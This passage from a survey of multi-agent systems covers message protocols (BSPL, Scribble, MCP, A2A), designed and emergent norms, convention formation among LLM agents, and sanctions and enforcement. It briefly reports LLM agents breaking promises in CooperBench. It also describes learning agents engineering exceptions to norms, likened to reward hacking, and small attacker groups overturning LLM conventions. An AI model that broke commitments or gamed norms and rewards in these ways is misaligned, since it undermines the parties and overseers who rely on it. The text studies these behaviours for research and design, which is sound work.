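This approach makes promises checkable only as far as the messages match the world. A seller can report a delivery even though the box was empty. The two parties can also disagree for a while, because each works out the state from the messages it has sent and received. If payment is due by the end of day 5 and the buyer sends it late that day, but the message arrives on day 6, the buyer's record shows a discharged commitment and the seller's shows a violated one. They need clocks that agree and a rule about whether the time of sending or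 of arrival counts.

### Fixed sequences and information needs

Some protocols restrict the order of messages more than the task requires. Chopra and colleagues illustrate this with a purchase that has three messages. After the buyer sends a request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship without waiting for each other, so either message can come first or the two can cross on the way.

In Scribble, a protocol language based on message sequences, a designer writes down the order of the messages and a tool works out each agent's part. The sequence "request, payment, shipment" works, but it prevents a trusting seller from shipping first. Scribble rejects a protocol that lets the buyer choose between this sequence and "request, shipment, payment", because the seller does not know which one the buyer has chosen. If the buyer chooses to receive the goods first, the buyer waits for the goods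 while the seller waits for the buyer to act. Researchers call this problem *nonlocal choice*, in which two agents have to make compatible choices but neither can see what the other has chosen.

Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, avoids the problem here by not specifying an order at all. Singh's language, BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), specifies only what information each message needs and what information it adds. Without its header, the purchase could look like this:

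```
Buyer  -> Seller : order   [out id, out item]
Seller -> Buyer  : goods   [in id, in item, out tracking]
Buyer  -> Seller : payment [in id, in item, out receipt]
```

"Out" marks information that the sender supplies for the first time, and "in" marks information that the sender must already have. The id is a key that distinguishes this purchase from all others. Once the buyer has sent the order, it knows the id and the item, so it can pay immediately. The seller learns the id and the item when the order arrives, and can ship from then on. An agent can tell whether it may send a message by checking only its own record of what it has sent and received.

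Chopra and colleagues also modelled the purchase in HAPN, a graphical language in which the whole system moves from one state to the next. The table compares the three approaches.

| | Payment first | Shipment first | Messages cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribble, with payment before shipment | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| HAPN | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| BSPL | allowed | allowed | allowed |

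A BSPL designer can still impose an order. Singh points out that customers pay first in a fast-food restaurant and last in a traditional one, although either order would work in both. To make the buyer pay first, the designer adds "in receipt" to the goods message, so the seller cannot ship until it has the receipt. The same technique can make two messages mutually exclusive. If "accept" and "reject" both supply the buyer's decision, the buyer can send only one of them, because each piece of information can have only one value per purchase.

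These few constraints leave the agents many choices. Chopra and Singh describe a purchase with a buyer, a seller, a bank and six types of message, and a checking tool found 658 different ways for it to unfold. In all of them, the bank transfers money only after the buyer has told it to, and the seller never both ships the goods and refunds the money. So a protocol can allow flexible timing and still strictly limit what matters to the parties.

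### How the protocol languages compare

Chopra and colleagues tested five languages on small examples like this one. Trace-C and Trace-F, like Scribble, describe a protocol by the sequences of messages it permits. The researchers judged Trace-F on the assumption that messages between any two agents arrive in the order they were sent.

| Criterion | Scribble | Trace-C | Trace-F | HAPN | BSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
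| Handles several purchases at once | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Keeps the details of a purchase consistent | No | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Provides a sound basis for commitments | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Lets messages cross | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lets an agent take part in other protocols | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lets an agent send without waiting for the receiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
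| Works if messages arrive out of order | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Consistency matters because a buyer who commits to pay for figs should not end up paying for jam. Scribble checks that the request and the offer each contain text where the item belongs, but not that both name the same item. The verdict on other protocols follows from Trace-C's strict definition of compliance, under which an agent may not see any message from outside the protocol. A seller that asks its supplier about new products before quoting a price would therefore break the pricing protocol.

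The difference in the last row matters in practice. Suppose a buyer accepts an offer and then instructs its bank to pay. The bank's transfer may reach the seller before the acceptance does, even if every connection delivers its messages in order, because the two messages travel over different connections. A Scribble seller ignores the transfer until the acceptance arrives, while a BSPL seller can deal with it immediately.

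BSPL's perfect score calls for some caution, since one of the evaluators designed the language and all three have worked on extending it. The criteria also reflect their view of what a decentralised system needs. On the other hand, the examples are small enough for readers to check, and researchers behind Scribble and Trace-F commented on the drafts. The evaluators also report that HAPN's designers found BSPL "more of a core calculus than a usable notation" and that, according to another comparison, HAPN and the trace languages came with programming tools that BSPL lacked. BSPL also makes some ordinary tasks harder. Information cannot change once an agent has supplied it, so a seller that wants to lower its price has to issue a new version of the offer with its own key. The evaluation makes a strong case that fixed sequences restrict agents needlessly, but it does not establish that most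 programmers would be better off with BSPL.

### What MCP and A2A specify

Developers of LLM agents mostly use newer standards, and Wooldridge describes two of them, MCP and A2A, as rapidly gaining adoption in 2026. MCP and A2A solve a different problem from BSPL.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a language model to tools. A server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the input. For a tool that books deliveries, the schema might require the package's weight to be a number. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and track their status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed". The messages can contain text, files or structured data.

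Both standards specify how to find a partner, format a message and track a call or task. They leave the business meaning to the developers, who often put it into ordinary language. With A2A, the depot could find the three trucks through their cards and ask each for a price. Truck 1 might reply, "We could probably do it for about €7." The format would be correct, but the depot would not know whether this was a binding bid. In the Contract Net, a bid has its own message type and always binds the truck. Developers can define such a message for use with A2A, but the trucks' makers then have to agree on it separately.

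### Misunderstandings in teams of language models

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al.) objects to natural language between agents because it is ambiguous and uses many tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. For example, "A car is coming" can be information, a warning or a request. Failures caused by this ambiguity are hard to inspect or prevent because the sentence looks normal in the log.

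In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of LLM teams and sorted the teams' failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures were what they call inter-agent misalignment, such as withholding information, ignoring what another agent has said, or guessing instead of asking for clarification. This category also includes cases where an agent's actions don't match its own reasoning, so the one-third figure overstates the share of failures that come from communication.

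Clearer messages would fix only some of these problems. In Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game, the light was clearly on or off, but the two models had not agreed on what it meant. A protocol in which "on" means "cat" would have solved this. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents broke their promises. If an agent had formally committed to leaving a file alone until noon, its partner or a monitoring program could have detected the breach, but the commitment alone would not have stopped the agent from editing the file.

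### Formal messages or natural language

Researchers who want more structure disagree about what kind. La Malfa and colleagues call for open standards inspired by KQML and FIPA, which separate information from requests. Chopra and Singh consider both languages "of historical importance only". They argue that a handful of message types can never be enough, because people use messages in virtually unlimited ways, and they repeat the objection that nobody can check compliance in an open system. They want designers to define the messages for each application and attach commitments to them. This seems the better proposal for open systems, because labelling a sentence as a warning removes one ambiguity but leaves the receiver without knowing what the sender has committed to.

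Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, contrasts the "hard guardrails" of formal protocols with the "soft guardrails" of natural language. A protocol can be a hard guardrail because a small program called an adapter sits between an agent's reasoning and the network. The adapter records messages, works out which ones the agent may send next and offers only those. In *Kiko*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) developed a way to program such agents by writing only the part that chooses among the valid options. They prove that the resulting agents comply with the protocol and can still carry it out in every way it allows. A language model could make the choice. Whatever text it generated, it could not pay for an order it had never placed, but it could still place an unwise order.

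The main argument for natural language is that it works in situations no designer foresaw. If the harbour gate is closed, truck 1 can write to the depot and ask whether it may leave the parcel next door. Under a formal protocol with no message for this, it can only fail to deliver. Natural language also saves work, as Chopra and Singh acknowledge when they list "minimal knowledge engineering" among the features of current LLM agents. Somebody has to write a formal protocol for every kind of business, and all the parties have to adopt it.

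This side has some historical support. Kampik and colleagues found in 2022 that FIPA's standards had received little attention in recent years and that industry had barely begun to adopt the programming methods of multi-agent research. MCP and A2A specify much less and spread much faster. But FIPA's standards came out long before language models could make agents widely useful, so their poor reception may have had little to do with formality.

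Language models may also reduce the effort of writing protocols. Chopra and Singh suggest using them to draft protocols and norms, with verification tools to catch mistakes. Both they and La Malfa and colleagues argue from principle and examples, and neither group reports an experiment comparing formal messages with free text for the same LLM agents on the same task. Until someone runs one, a mix of the two seems reasonable. The price, the deadline and the fact that a bid is binding can go into fields with fixed meanings, and the closed gate can go into a text field.

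### Two messages in the aisle

The two robots at the aisle can settle who passes first with two messages. A asks to go first, and B grants the request and waits while A enters. This leaves only one of the four joint actions, and neither robot has to know anything about the other's plans or values.

The grant can also create a commitment. For example, B might commit to staying out until A reports that it has left the aisle, or for 30 seconds at most. If A breaks down before it enters, B is free again after 30 seconds. But B cannot tell from silence alone whether A has stalled at the entrance, stalled halfway through, or passed and lost its radio link, so B has to look before it enters.

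The exchange fails if both robots send their requests at the same moment, because each then receives a request while waiting for an answer to its own. If both give way, the aisle stays empty, and if both treat the other's request as permission, they collide. This is another nonlocal choice, and BSPL does not remove it automatically. Singh says that a designer can analyse a protocol for such conflicts and make sure one role controls the decision. The aisle protocol could state that the northbound robot's request wins whenever two requests cross.

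"Southbound wins" would work just as well, so the rule is a convention, and the robots must share it before they meet. They could instead attach a random number to each request and let the robot with the higher number go first, drawing again after a tie. That would be fairer to southbound robots, but both robots would still have to know in advance that the higher number wins.

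## How norms are written, designed and learned

"The northbound robot's request wins" is a norm, and like most norms in everyday language it leaves a lot unstated. A programmer who wants robots to follow such a rule has to write down whom it applies to, whether it demands, allows or forbids something, what that something is, when the norm starts to apply and when it stops. For the aisle, one such norm could look like this:

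| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | any southbound robot |
| Must, may or must not | must not |
| What | enter the aisle |
| When | a northbound robot is in the aisle or waiting at its southern end |
| Until | that robot has left the aisle at the northern end |

This norm only partly implements "the northbound robot goes first". It rules out the two joint actions in which the southbound robot enters, but both robots could still wait. Leaving only one of the four joint actions requires a second norm that obliges the northbound robot to enter when the aisle is clear.

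If the northbound robot breaks down at the entrance, the event that would end the prohibition never happens. The programmer can fix this by adding "or until the northbound robot has not moved for 30 seconds".

A southbound robot that learns by trial and error might learn to exploit an exception by bringing it about itself, for instance by asking the northbound robot to stay where it is for 30 seconds. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted.

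### Obligations, permissions and conflicts

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, one of the three is enough to define the others. If O(a) means that action a is obligatory, then a is forbidden when O(not a) holds, and permitted when O(not a) does not hold. A robot may therefore do anything that no norm forbids, so designers write explicit permissions mostly to make exceptions. For example, a warehouse might forbid robots to enter the charging bay during loading but permit it for those with less than 10% of their battery left.

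Two norms conflict when both apply to an agent and it cannot comply with both. In the simplest case, one norm requires an action and another forbids it. Other conflicts are harder to spot. Suppose that robots must not stop in front of a fire door, and that the fire door is next to the northern end of the aisle. A southbound robot arrives there while a northbound one is coming through, and a third robot pulls up behind it. The southbound robot must not enter the aisle, must not stay where it is, and cannot go back. Both norms are sensible, and comparing their wording would not reveal the conflict, because it depends on where the door is and how busy the warehouse is.

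Legal systems have priority rules for conflicts between norms. A later norm can override an earlier one, a specific norm can override a general one, and a higher authority's norm can override a lower authority's. These rules can also conflict, for example when the earlier norm is more specific. Alcaraz describes a system called Jiminy that instead compares the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and can reach a decision even when no action fully complies with the norms. This kind of reasoning is easy to inspect but works poorly in large, uncertain environments. Agents that learn to comply through penalties do better there, but it is hard to tell which norm they will favour in a conflict.

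A designer can write norms before the system starts, a program can generate them while the system runs, or they can emerge as agents adapt to one another. Researchers often associate written norms with law and emergent ones with social life, though *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) notes that emergence may play a role in legal systems too.

### Laws designed in advance

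In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford aimed to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) use this project to argue for a few general laws, such as keeping to the right, that would prevent most encounters between robots from becoming a problem. No single programmer could control all the robots, especially as people added and removed them. Robots that had to negotiate or call a central controller at every encounter might do little else.

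Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any state where condition φ holds. A stricter law leaves an agent fewer actions but makes the results of the remaining ones more predictable. For example, a car that turns left at a junction without traffic rules may complete the turn or crash, but the right rules allow its planner to treat the turn as certain to succeed.

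A good law has to balance these two effects. The designer first lists the *focal states*, which are the situations an agent may need to reach or start from, such as being at a particular loading point. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, some legal plan is certain to take the agent from s₁ to s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful.

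The definition also explains what went wrong in the aisle. The prohibition without a time limit meets the definition if the designer's model leaves out breakdowns, but not if it includes them, because then no legal plan is certain to get the southbound robot through. The guarantee therefore covers only the events the designer included in the model.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this with 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which each variable must be made true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", holds. They turn each clause into a step that the agent has to take, and each of the clause's three parts into an action that might accomplish the step. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for "not x". A useful law must give the agent an action that works at every step,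 so finding one also solves the puzzle.

Finding a law is NP-complete in general, but designers have to do it only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes manageable for some types of agent. One type has a state made up of a few separate components, such as a robot's location, orientation and arm position, with only a few laws affecting each component. Another type has few possible actions in any state and a fixed number of focal states. Between any two focal states, there must also be a plan that is short and always passes through the same states. Without the limit on focal states or either requirement on plans, the problem is NP-complete again.

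Shoham and Tennenholtz also wrote several traffic laws by hand for robots on an n × n grid. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell.

The first law is for robots that cannot sense each other. They all move constantly along one fixed loop that passes through every cell, so none ever catches up with another. This is safe but slow. On a 100 × 100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

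The second law is for robots that can detect others in adjacent cells. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, alternating in direction. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its destination, where stricter rules about waiting and direction apply. A trip that takes t steps on an empty grid can be completed in about t + 2n steps under this law, where n is the width of the grid, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long as it would without other robots. On long trips the robot uses almost no extra energy, since it spends most of the delay standing still. These guarantees assume a large grid with relatively few robots, on the order of √n.

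A third law works for more robots, up to nearly n. All of them repeatedly travel from a cell near the bottom right corner to the top left corner, then return along the top row and the right-hand column. On the way to the top left corner, each robot may take any shortest path. These paths are all the same length, so a robot that set off earlier is always closer to the corner, and two robots can never be in the same cell. Every robot reaches its goal within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100 × 100 grid, and doesn't need sensors. The law strictly limits direction and timing but leaves the route open, so a robot can often visit several destinations in one round. It may need another round if they don't all lie on one shortest path.

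There may be many useful laws for the same system. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one with as few constraints as possible. An agent then has the most freedom to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without getting in the way of others.

All these guarantees depend on every agent obeying the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that this is a natural assumption when one designer supplies both the law and the agents, but that when the agents have different designers, some of them may consider some laws irrational. In an open system, agents therefore need a reason to comply.

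### Norms generated while the system runs

A designer who works in advance also needs a detailed model of the system, which is hard to get if agents come and go. In *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2013), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced IRON, a program that monitors a running system and writes norms for it. They tested it on a simulated road junction, a 19 × 19 grid where three new cars arrived at every time step. A norm in IRON consists of a condition, a deontic term and an action. The condition describes what a car sees in the three cells to its left, in front and to its right. Each car rechecks the condition at every step, so the norm doesn't need an "until" clause.

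IRON starts without any norms and repeats the following cycle.

1. **Detect a conflict.** IRON compares what happened at each spot with the situation one step earlier. At the junction, a conflict is a collision.
2. **Propose a norm.** IRON takes what a car saw just before the collision and makes it the condition of a new norm, such as "if there is a car on your left heading right, another in front heading right, and nothing on your right, you must stop".
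3. **Evaluate the norms.** Each norm gets a score for effectiveness, based on what happens when cars follow it, and one for necessity, based on what happens when they break it.
4. **Generalise or drop.** If norms that differ only in what is on the right all score well, IRON replaces them with one that ignores the right-hand cell. If a general norm does badly, IRON splits it up again, and it deactivates specific norms that do badly.

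The scores are running averages, and a collision counts for more than a safe outcome. In the experiments, the latest evidence on effectiveness was

safe uses / (safe uses + 5 × uses that ended in a collision)

and the evidence on necessity was

2 × harmful violations / (2 × harmful violations + harmless violations).

Suppose cars follow a norm ten times, with one collision, and break it ten times, with three collisions. The evidence is then 9/14 (about 0.64) for effectiveness and 6/13 (about 0.46) for necessity. IRON generalised norms only if both scores stayed reliably above 0.6, and dropped a norm if either stayed below 0.2.

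Morales and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with cars that ignored the norms in 30% of their decisions. In every run, IRON arrived at a stable set of norms that prevented all collisions as long as cars complied. In one typical run, it created the first norm at step 13 and the last at step 3,215, and after trying 16 norms it ended up with these four:

| A car must stop if it sees | Effectiveness | Necessity |
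|---|---|---|
| a car on its left heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| cars on its left and in front, both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| cars in front and on its right, both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| a car in front heading the same way as itself | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm has a low necessity score because following another car closely rarely ends in a collision. IRON kept the norm because collisions do occasionally happen this way. Effectiveness stayed below 1 because IRON cannot identify which norm was responsible for a collision and attributes the collision to every norm involved.

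With these norms, cars crossed the grid in 27 steps on average, compared with 19 on an empty road and 46 with traffic lights. The comparison with traffic lights favors IRON somewhat, because the lights let only one of the four lanes move at a time. IRON's tolerance of disobedience is more impressive. It found a stable set of norms in every run even when cars broke the norms half the time, and failed completely only at violation rates above 80%. With violation rates below 50%, the 100 runs produced about 20 different sets of norms, so much of what IRON settles on depends on chance.

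Some disobedience is helpful, because IRON can assess whether a norm is necessary only when an agent breaks it. If every car complied, an unnecessary norm could stay in force forever. IRON also has to observe accidents before it can prevent them, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with real cars. Someone must also define what counts as a conflict. If IRON monitored the two robots at the aisle and recognised only collisions, it could require both to stop whenever they saw each other and fail to detect that neither was getting through.

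Morales later placed IRON in a family of such methods in a doctoral thesis. The most basic one is designed only to prevent undesirable situations, while IRON and another method, SIMON, are also designed to keep the set of norms compact.

### Conventions that emerge

IRON still needs a central program that observes the agents and announces the norms, but agents can also arrive at a convention without one. Suppose robots in a warehouse meet in random pairs, and each pair passes smoothly only if both keep to the same side. If a share q of the robots keeps right, a robot that keeps right passes smoothly with probability q, and one that keeps left with probability 1 − q. Once q is above one half, keeping right works better, so robots that learn from experience switch to it. This increases q, which makes keeping right work better still. If the robots start out evenly divided, chance determines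 which side first gains a majority.

Researchers began simulating this process in the 1990s. In *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (1995), Walker and Wooldridge asked how a group can reach global agreement when each agent has only local information. Each agent in their model follows one of several possible conventions and may change it based on its experience. They compared sixteen rules for when to change. Under one rule, an agent switches when it has met more agents that follow another convention than follow its own. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied a rule called "highest cumulative reward", under which an agent chooses the action that has earned it the most so far. They simulated a basic coordination game to measure how the amount of memory and the frequency of updates affect the process.

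These agents followed programmed rules for revising their choices. Language models come with no such rule, and Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether they reach conventions anyway. In their main experiment, 24 agents running on the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents could see their last five interactions but were not told that they belonged to a larger group.

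Two agents that choose at random match only one time in ten and lose 35 points each on average. The populations still reached full agreement on one letter. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly. By contrast, the players in Hayler and colleagues' cat-and-dog game often failed to coordinate because they had no shared history.

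### A bias that first choices do not reveal

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all of them work equally well, and the most frequent winners differed between models. Some models preferred certain letters, which could explain this, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found the same pattern where agents had no measurable preference at the start. They traced how it arises in Llama 3.1 with a choice between two letters, Q and M.

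In their first interaction, agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a success an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched, so M's overall share in the second interaction was still close to half, at 48.7%. A preference for M appeared in the third interaction. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. These two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Across the likely histories, M's share in the third interaction rose to 56%. From then on, agents met M more often, succeeded with it more often, and kept choosing it.

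Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test alignment in groups, since tests of isolated agents can miss such biases. This is sensible advice, but the bias comes partly from the individual agents. The researchers found it by giving a single agent different histories and recording its choices. Developers could do the same before deployment, although the number of possible histories grows quickly with more options or longer memories.

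The bias also affects how stable a convention is. The researchers took populations that had agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no committed agents were added.

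In an open system, this is a security problem, because an attacker may need only a few agents to change a convention that everyone else relies on. A company also cannot assume its agents will keep a convention just because they all start with it. An explicit norm in their prompts might make them keep it, but the agents in this experiment had only their memories to guide them.

Group size matters too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction can strengthen a model's individual preference, create a new one or override it, and that group size has a non-linear effect. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity*, which describes this work, a population above a certain size settles on the same word every time. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and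 the pair of words. To study the largest populations, the researchers replaced the language models with simple simulated agents that chose words with the same probabilities.

Newer models are also open to group influence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers groups of 20 to 500 agents running on GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B, with each agent holding one of two opposing opinions. The researchers measured how strongly the majority pulled an agent towards its opinion, and how strongly the agent favoured one opinion regardless of the majority. In larger groups, the majority's pull was about the same or slightly stronger, while the agents' own preference tended to be weaker. A large group is therefore at least as likely as a small one to get stuck on an opinion its members would not favour on their own.

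### Who supplies the stakes

*In Search of Machine Normativity* raises a more basic objection to experiments like the naming game. The experimenters told the agents that matching letters would earn points and that they should collect as many as possible. Earlier mathematical models had predicted that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiment therefore shows that language models can sustain a norm when given an incentive to, but not which norms they would form without one. To find out, the paper proposes comparing agents given explicit payoffs with agents given only vague instructions, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

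The paper also treats a regularity as a norm only if different groups could have settled on different ones under similar conditions. The naming game meets this requirement only weakly because of the collective bias, and it fails the requirement when populations are large enough that they all choose the same word. This matters for the study of norms, but it mostly helps coordination, because the designer can predict what the agents will agree on.

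The objection about stakes also matters less to someone who runs a warehouse, because they decide what the robots gain by passing each other smoothly. It is more serious in open systems, where often nobody has set the payoffs. The paper gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. It is told to "get a good deal", but its training also inclines it to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. If many such agents trade with each other, they may develop norms about how hard to bargain, and a naming game with fixed payoffs is little help in predicting those norms.

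## How norms are enforced

Suppose every robot in a warehouse has to slow down at junctions. If all the others do, one robot that races through saves time and rarely hits anything, because the others are moving slowly enough to avoid it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein raise this kind of objection to Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, where they write that an agent "might do better by breaking them" when everyone else obeys.

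Some norms don't have this problem. If the northbound robot is certain to enter the aisle, the southbound robot gains nothing by entering too, since the two would collide. Zlotkin and Rosenschein try to design stable rules, meaning rules that no agent has an incentive to break. The speed limit is not stable, so the warehouse has to make speeding impossible or ensure that robots gain nothing by it.

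### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, for example with a controller that limits a robot's motor near junctions. Kiko's adapters do the same for communication by offering an agent only the messages that its protocol allows. Enforcement leaves the action possible, but someone watches for it and attaches consequences to it.

Regimentation requires control of the environment. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, illustrate this with a bank, which can prevent overdrafts because the accounts exist in its own computers, but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, an online marketplace can refuse a late bid but cannot make a seller post the goods.

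Where regimentation is available, nobody has to detect or punish violations, but it allows only the exceptions that the designer thought of. For example, a robot whose motor limits its speed cannot go faster to escape a falling pallet. If the limit were enforced by a fine instead, the robot could break it and explain why afterwards.

Enforcement takes more work. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, build on a model that divides it into five tasks, which one agent or several can perform:

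- The detector notices actions that a norm covers.
- The evaluator decides whether an action broke the norm and which sanction fits, if any.
- The executor applies the sanction.
- The controller checks whether the sanction had an effect.
- The legislator revises norms and sanctions in the light of experience.

Noriega and colleagues point out that detection is often easier for obligations than for prohibitions. An agent that has paid its bill has a reason to prove it, but no agent volunteers evidence that it has broken a prohibition, so the monitor has to watch everything. The monitor also has to know who each agent is, because an agent that can return under a new name has little to fear from losing its account.

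Sanctions can compensate the victim, discourage the offender or both, and they need not be fines. In Yan and colleagues' example of a yoghurt bottling plant, a valve-control program with a poor record of filling bottles must adjust its estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, it must start a cleaning procedure. After five, the plant stops giving orders to that filling station.

### How large a sanction has to be

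Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a norm, p the probability that someone detects the violation, and S the loss the sanction imposes on the agent. On average, a violation gains the agent g − pS, so it is a net loss only if pS is greater than g. If speeding through a junction is worth 10 to a robot and the monitor detects one violation in four, the sanction has to exceed 10/0.25 = 40 to make speeding a net loss. A sanction of 30 would take away only 7.5 on average, leaving the robot 2.5 better off per violation.

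A designer can monitor less if the sanctions are harsher. If the monitor catches only one violation in twenty, the sanction has to exceed 200. But this works only if the robot or its owner has that much to lose. If they can lose at most 100, the monitor has to catch more than one violation in ten.

The gain has to include everything the agent earns before the sanction arrives. If the monitor checks only after every fourth junction, and still has a one-in-four chance of noticing that a robot has been speeding, the robot gains 40 between checks and the sanction has to exceed 160. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for firms that collude as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of triggering sanctions within a monitoring period, S is the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit per round. If the monitoring period lasts several rounds, Δπ understates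 the gain.

The calculation also assumes that agents know p and S and act on them. Programmers can build agents that do, and Yan and colleagues describe a framework in which agents compare the expected utility of obeying a norm with that of breaking it. But only experiments can establish how LLM agents respond.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

If the warehouse has no central monitor, the robots have to report each other. Suppose filing a report takes time worth 2 to the robot that files it. All the robots benefit from safer junctions, so each would rather leave the reporting to the others. If none of them reports, the probability of detection, p, falls to zero and no sanction is large enough to deter violations.

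A metanorm addresses this by punishing those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored the idea in 1986 with simulated players that could punish each other for defecting, though doing so lowered their own scores. This did not reliably establish a norm, so Axelrod also let players punish anyone who had seen a defection and ignored it. In the warehouse, a robot that saw another speeding and stayed silent would risk a fine. By the same calculation as before, that fine deters silence if it exceeds 2 divided by the chance of detection.

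If robots must punish those that fail to punish a violation, then robots that neglect this duty must be punished too, and so on. Axelrod stopped this regress by assuming that players are as vengeful towards those who fail to punish as towards the original defector, a "critical assumption" quoted by Levy (2016) in *9.S916, Fall 2016, Homework 2*, a university assignment. A designer who builds all the robots can give them this trait. In an open system, where robots come from different makers, some makers will leave it out because punishing takes up their robots' time. Even in simulations of Axelrod's model, the norm can collapse over long runs.

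Programmers can also write a metanorm explicitly. In Yan and colleagues' example, an agent called alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program issues a fine, and a second agent, bob, has two seconds to apply it. If bob does nothing, the program issues a sanction recording that he should be removed from the system, but something in the environment has to remove him. The chain of enforcement therefore ends in regimentation, with a party that can shut bob out.

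### An auction as an electronic institution

An electronic institution is a software counterpart of an institution such as an auction house, with its staff, rooms and rules. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. An agent that wants to buy copper would go through the auction as follows.

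1. It enters in the role of trader. It cannot become the trade manager, because only the institution's own staff agents may play that role.
2. In the meeting room, it tells the trade manager that it wants copper. The meeting room is a *scene*, a conversation with a protocol that determines who may say what to whom at each point.
3. When the manager has found traders with matching interests, they move to a trading room, which is another scene. On the way, the agent changes its role from trader to buyer.
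4. In the trading room, it makes offers within the limits of the protocol. In an English auction, for example, the protocol would accept a bid only if it was higher than the last one.
5. What the agent says can oblige it to say something else in a later scene. For example, a rule could require a buyer that has agreed on €500 in the trading room to pay that amount in a payment room.

Before the institution opens, a tool called ISLANDER checks the design for errors. It makes sure that agents cannot get stuck between scenes and can reach the scene where they must fulfil each obligation. A second program, AMELI, runs the institution and enforces its rules.

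This design combines the two ways of dealing with disobedience. According to Noriega and colleagues, electronic institutions originally relied on regimentation, in which a forbidden move, such as a bid that is too low, has no effect. Payment of the €500 is harder to regiment if the money is in a bank account outside the institution. The designer must either require a deposit in advance or have a way to find out who has not paid and sanction them.

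The moves that rules allow can affect outcomes even when there are no sanctions. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four LLM buyers and four LLM sellers trade under five sets of market rules, with the same instructions about payoffs. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, the agents achieved 88.6% of the maximum possible gain from trade. When the rules paired buyers and sellers at random and let each side make one proposal, the agents achieved only 56.4%.

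The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% in the call market but 35% in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer or post their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the continuous auction (81%) than in the call market (64%). This makes it harder to choose rules for an open institution, whose designer does not know which models will take part.

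### A written ban compared with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether LLM agents obey a norm that nobody enforces. Two simulated firms sold the same two products, and every round each firm chose how much of both to produce, up to 100 units in total. Prices fell as the firms' combined output rose. Economists call this setup Cournot competition. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit.

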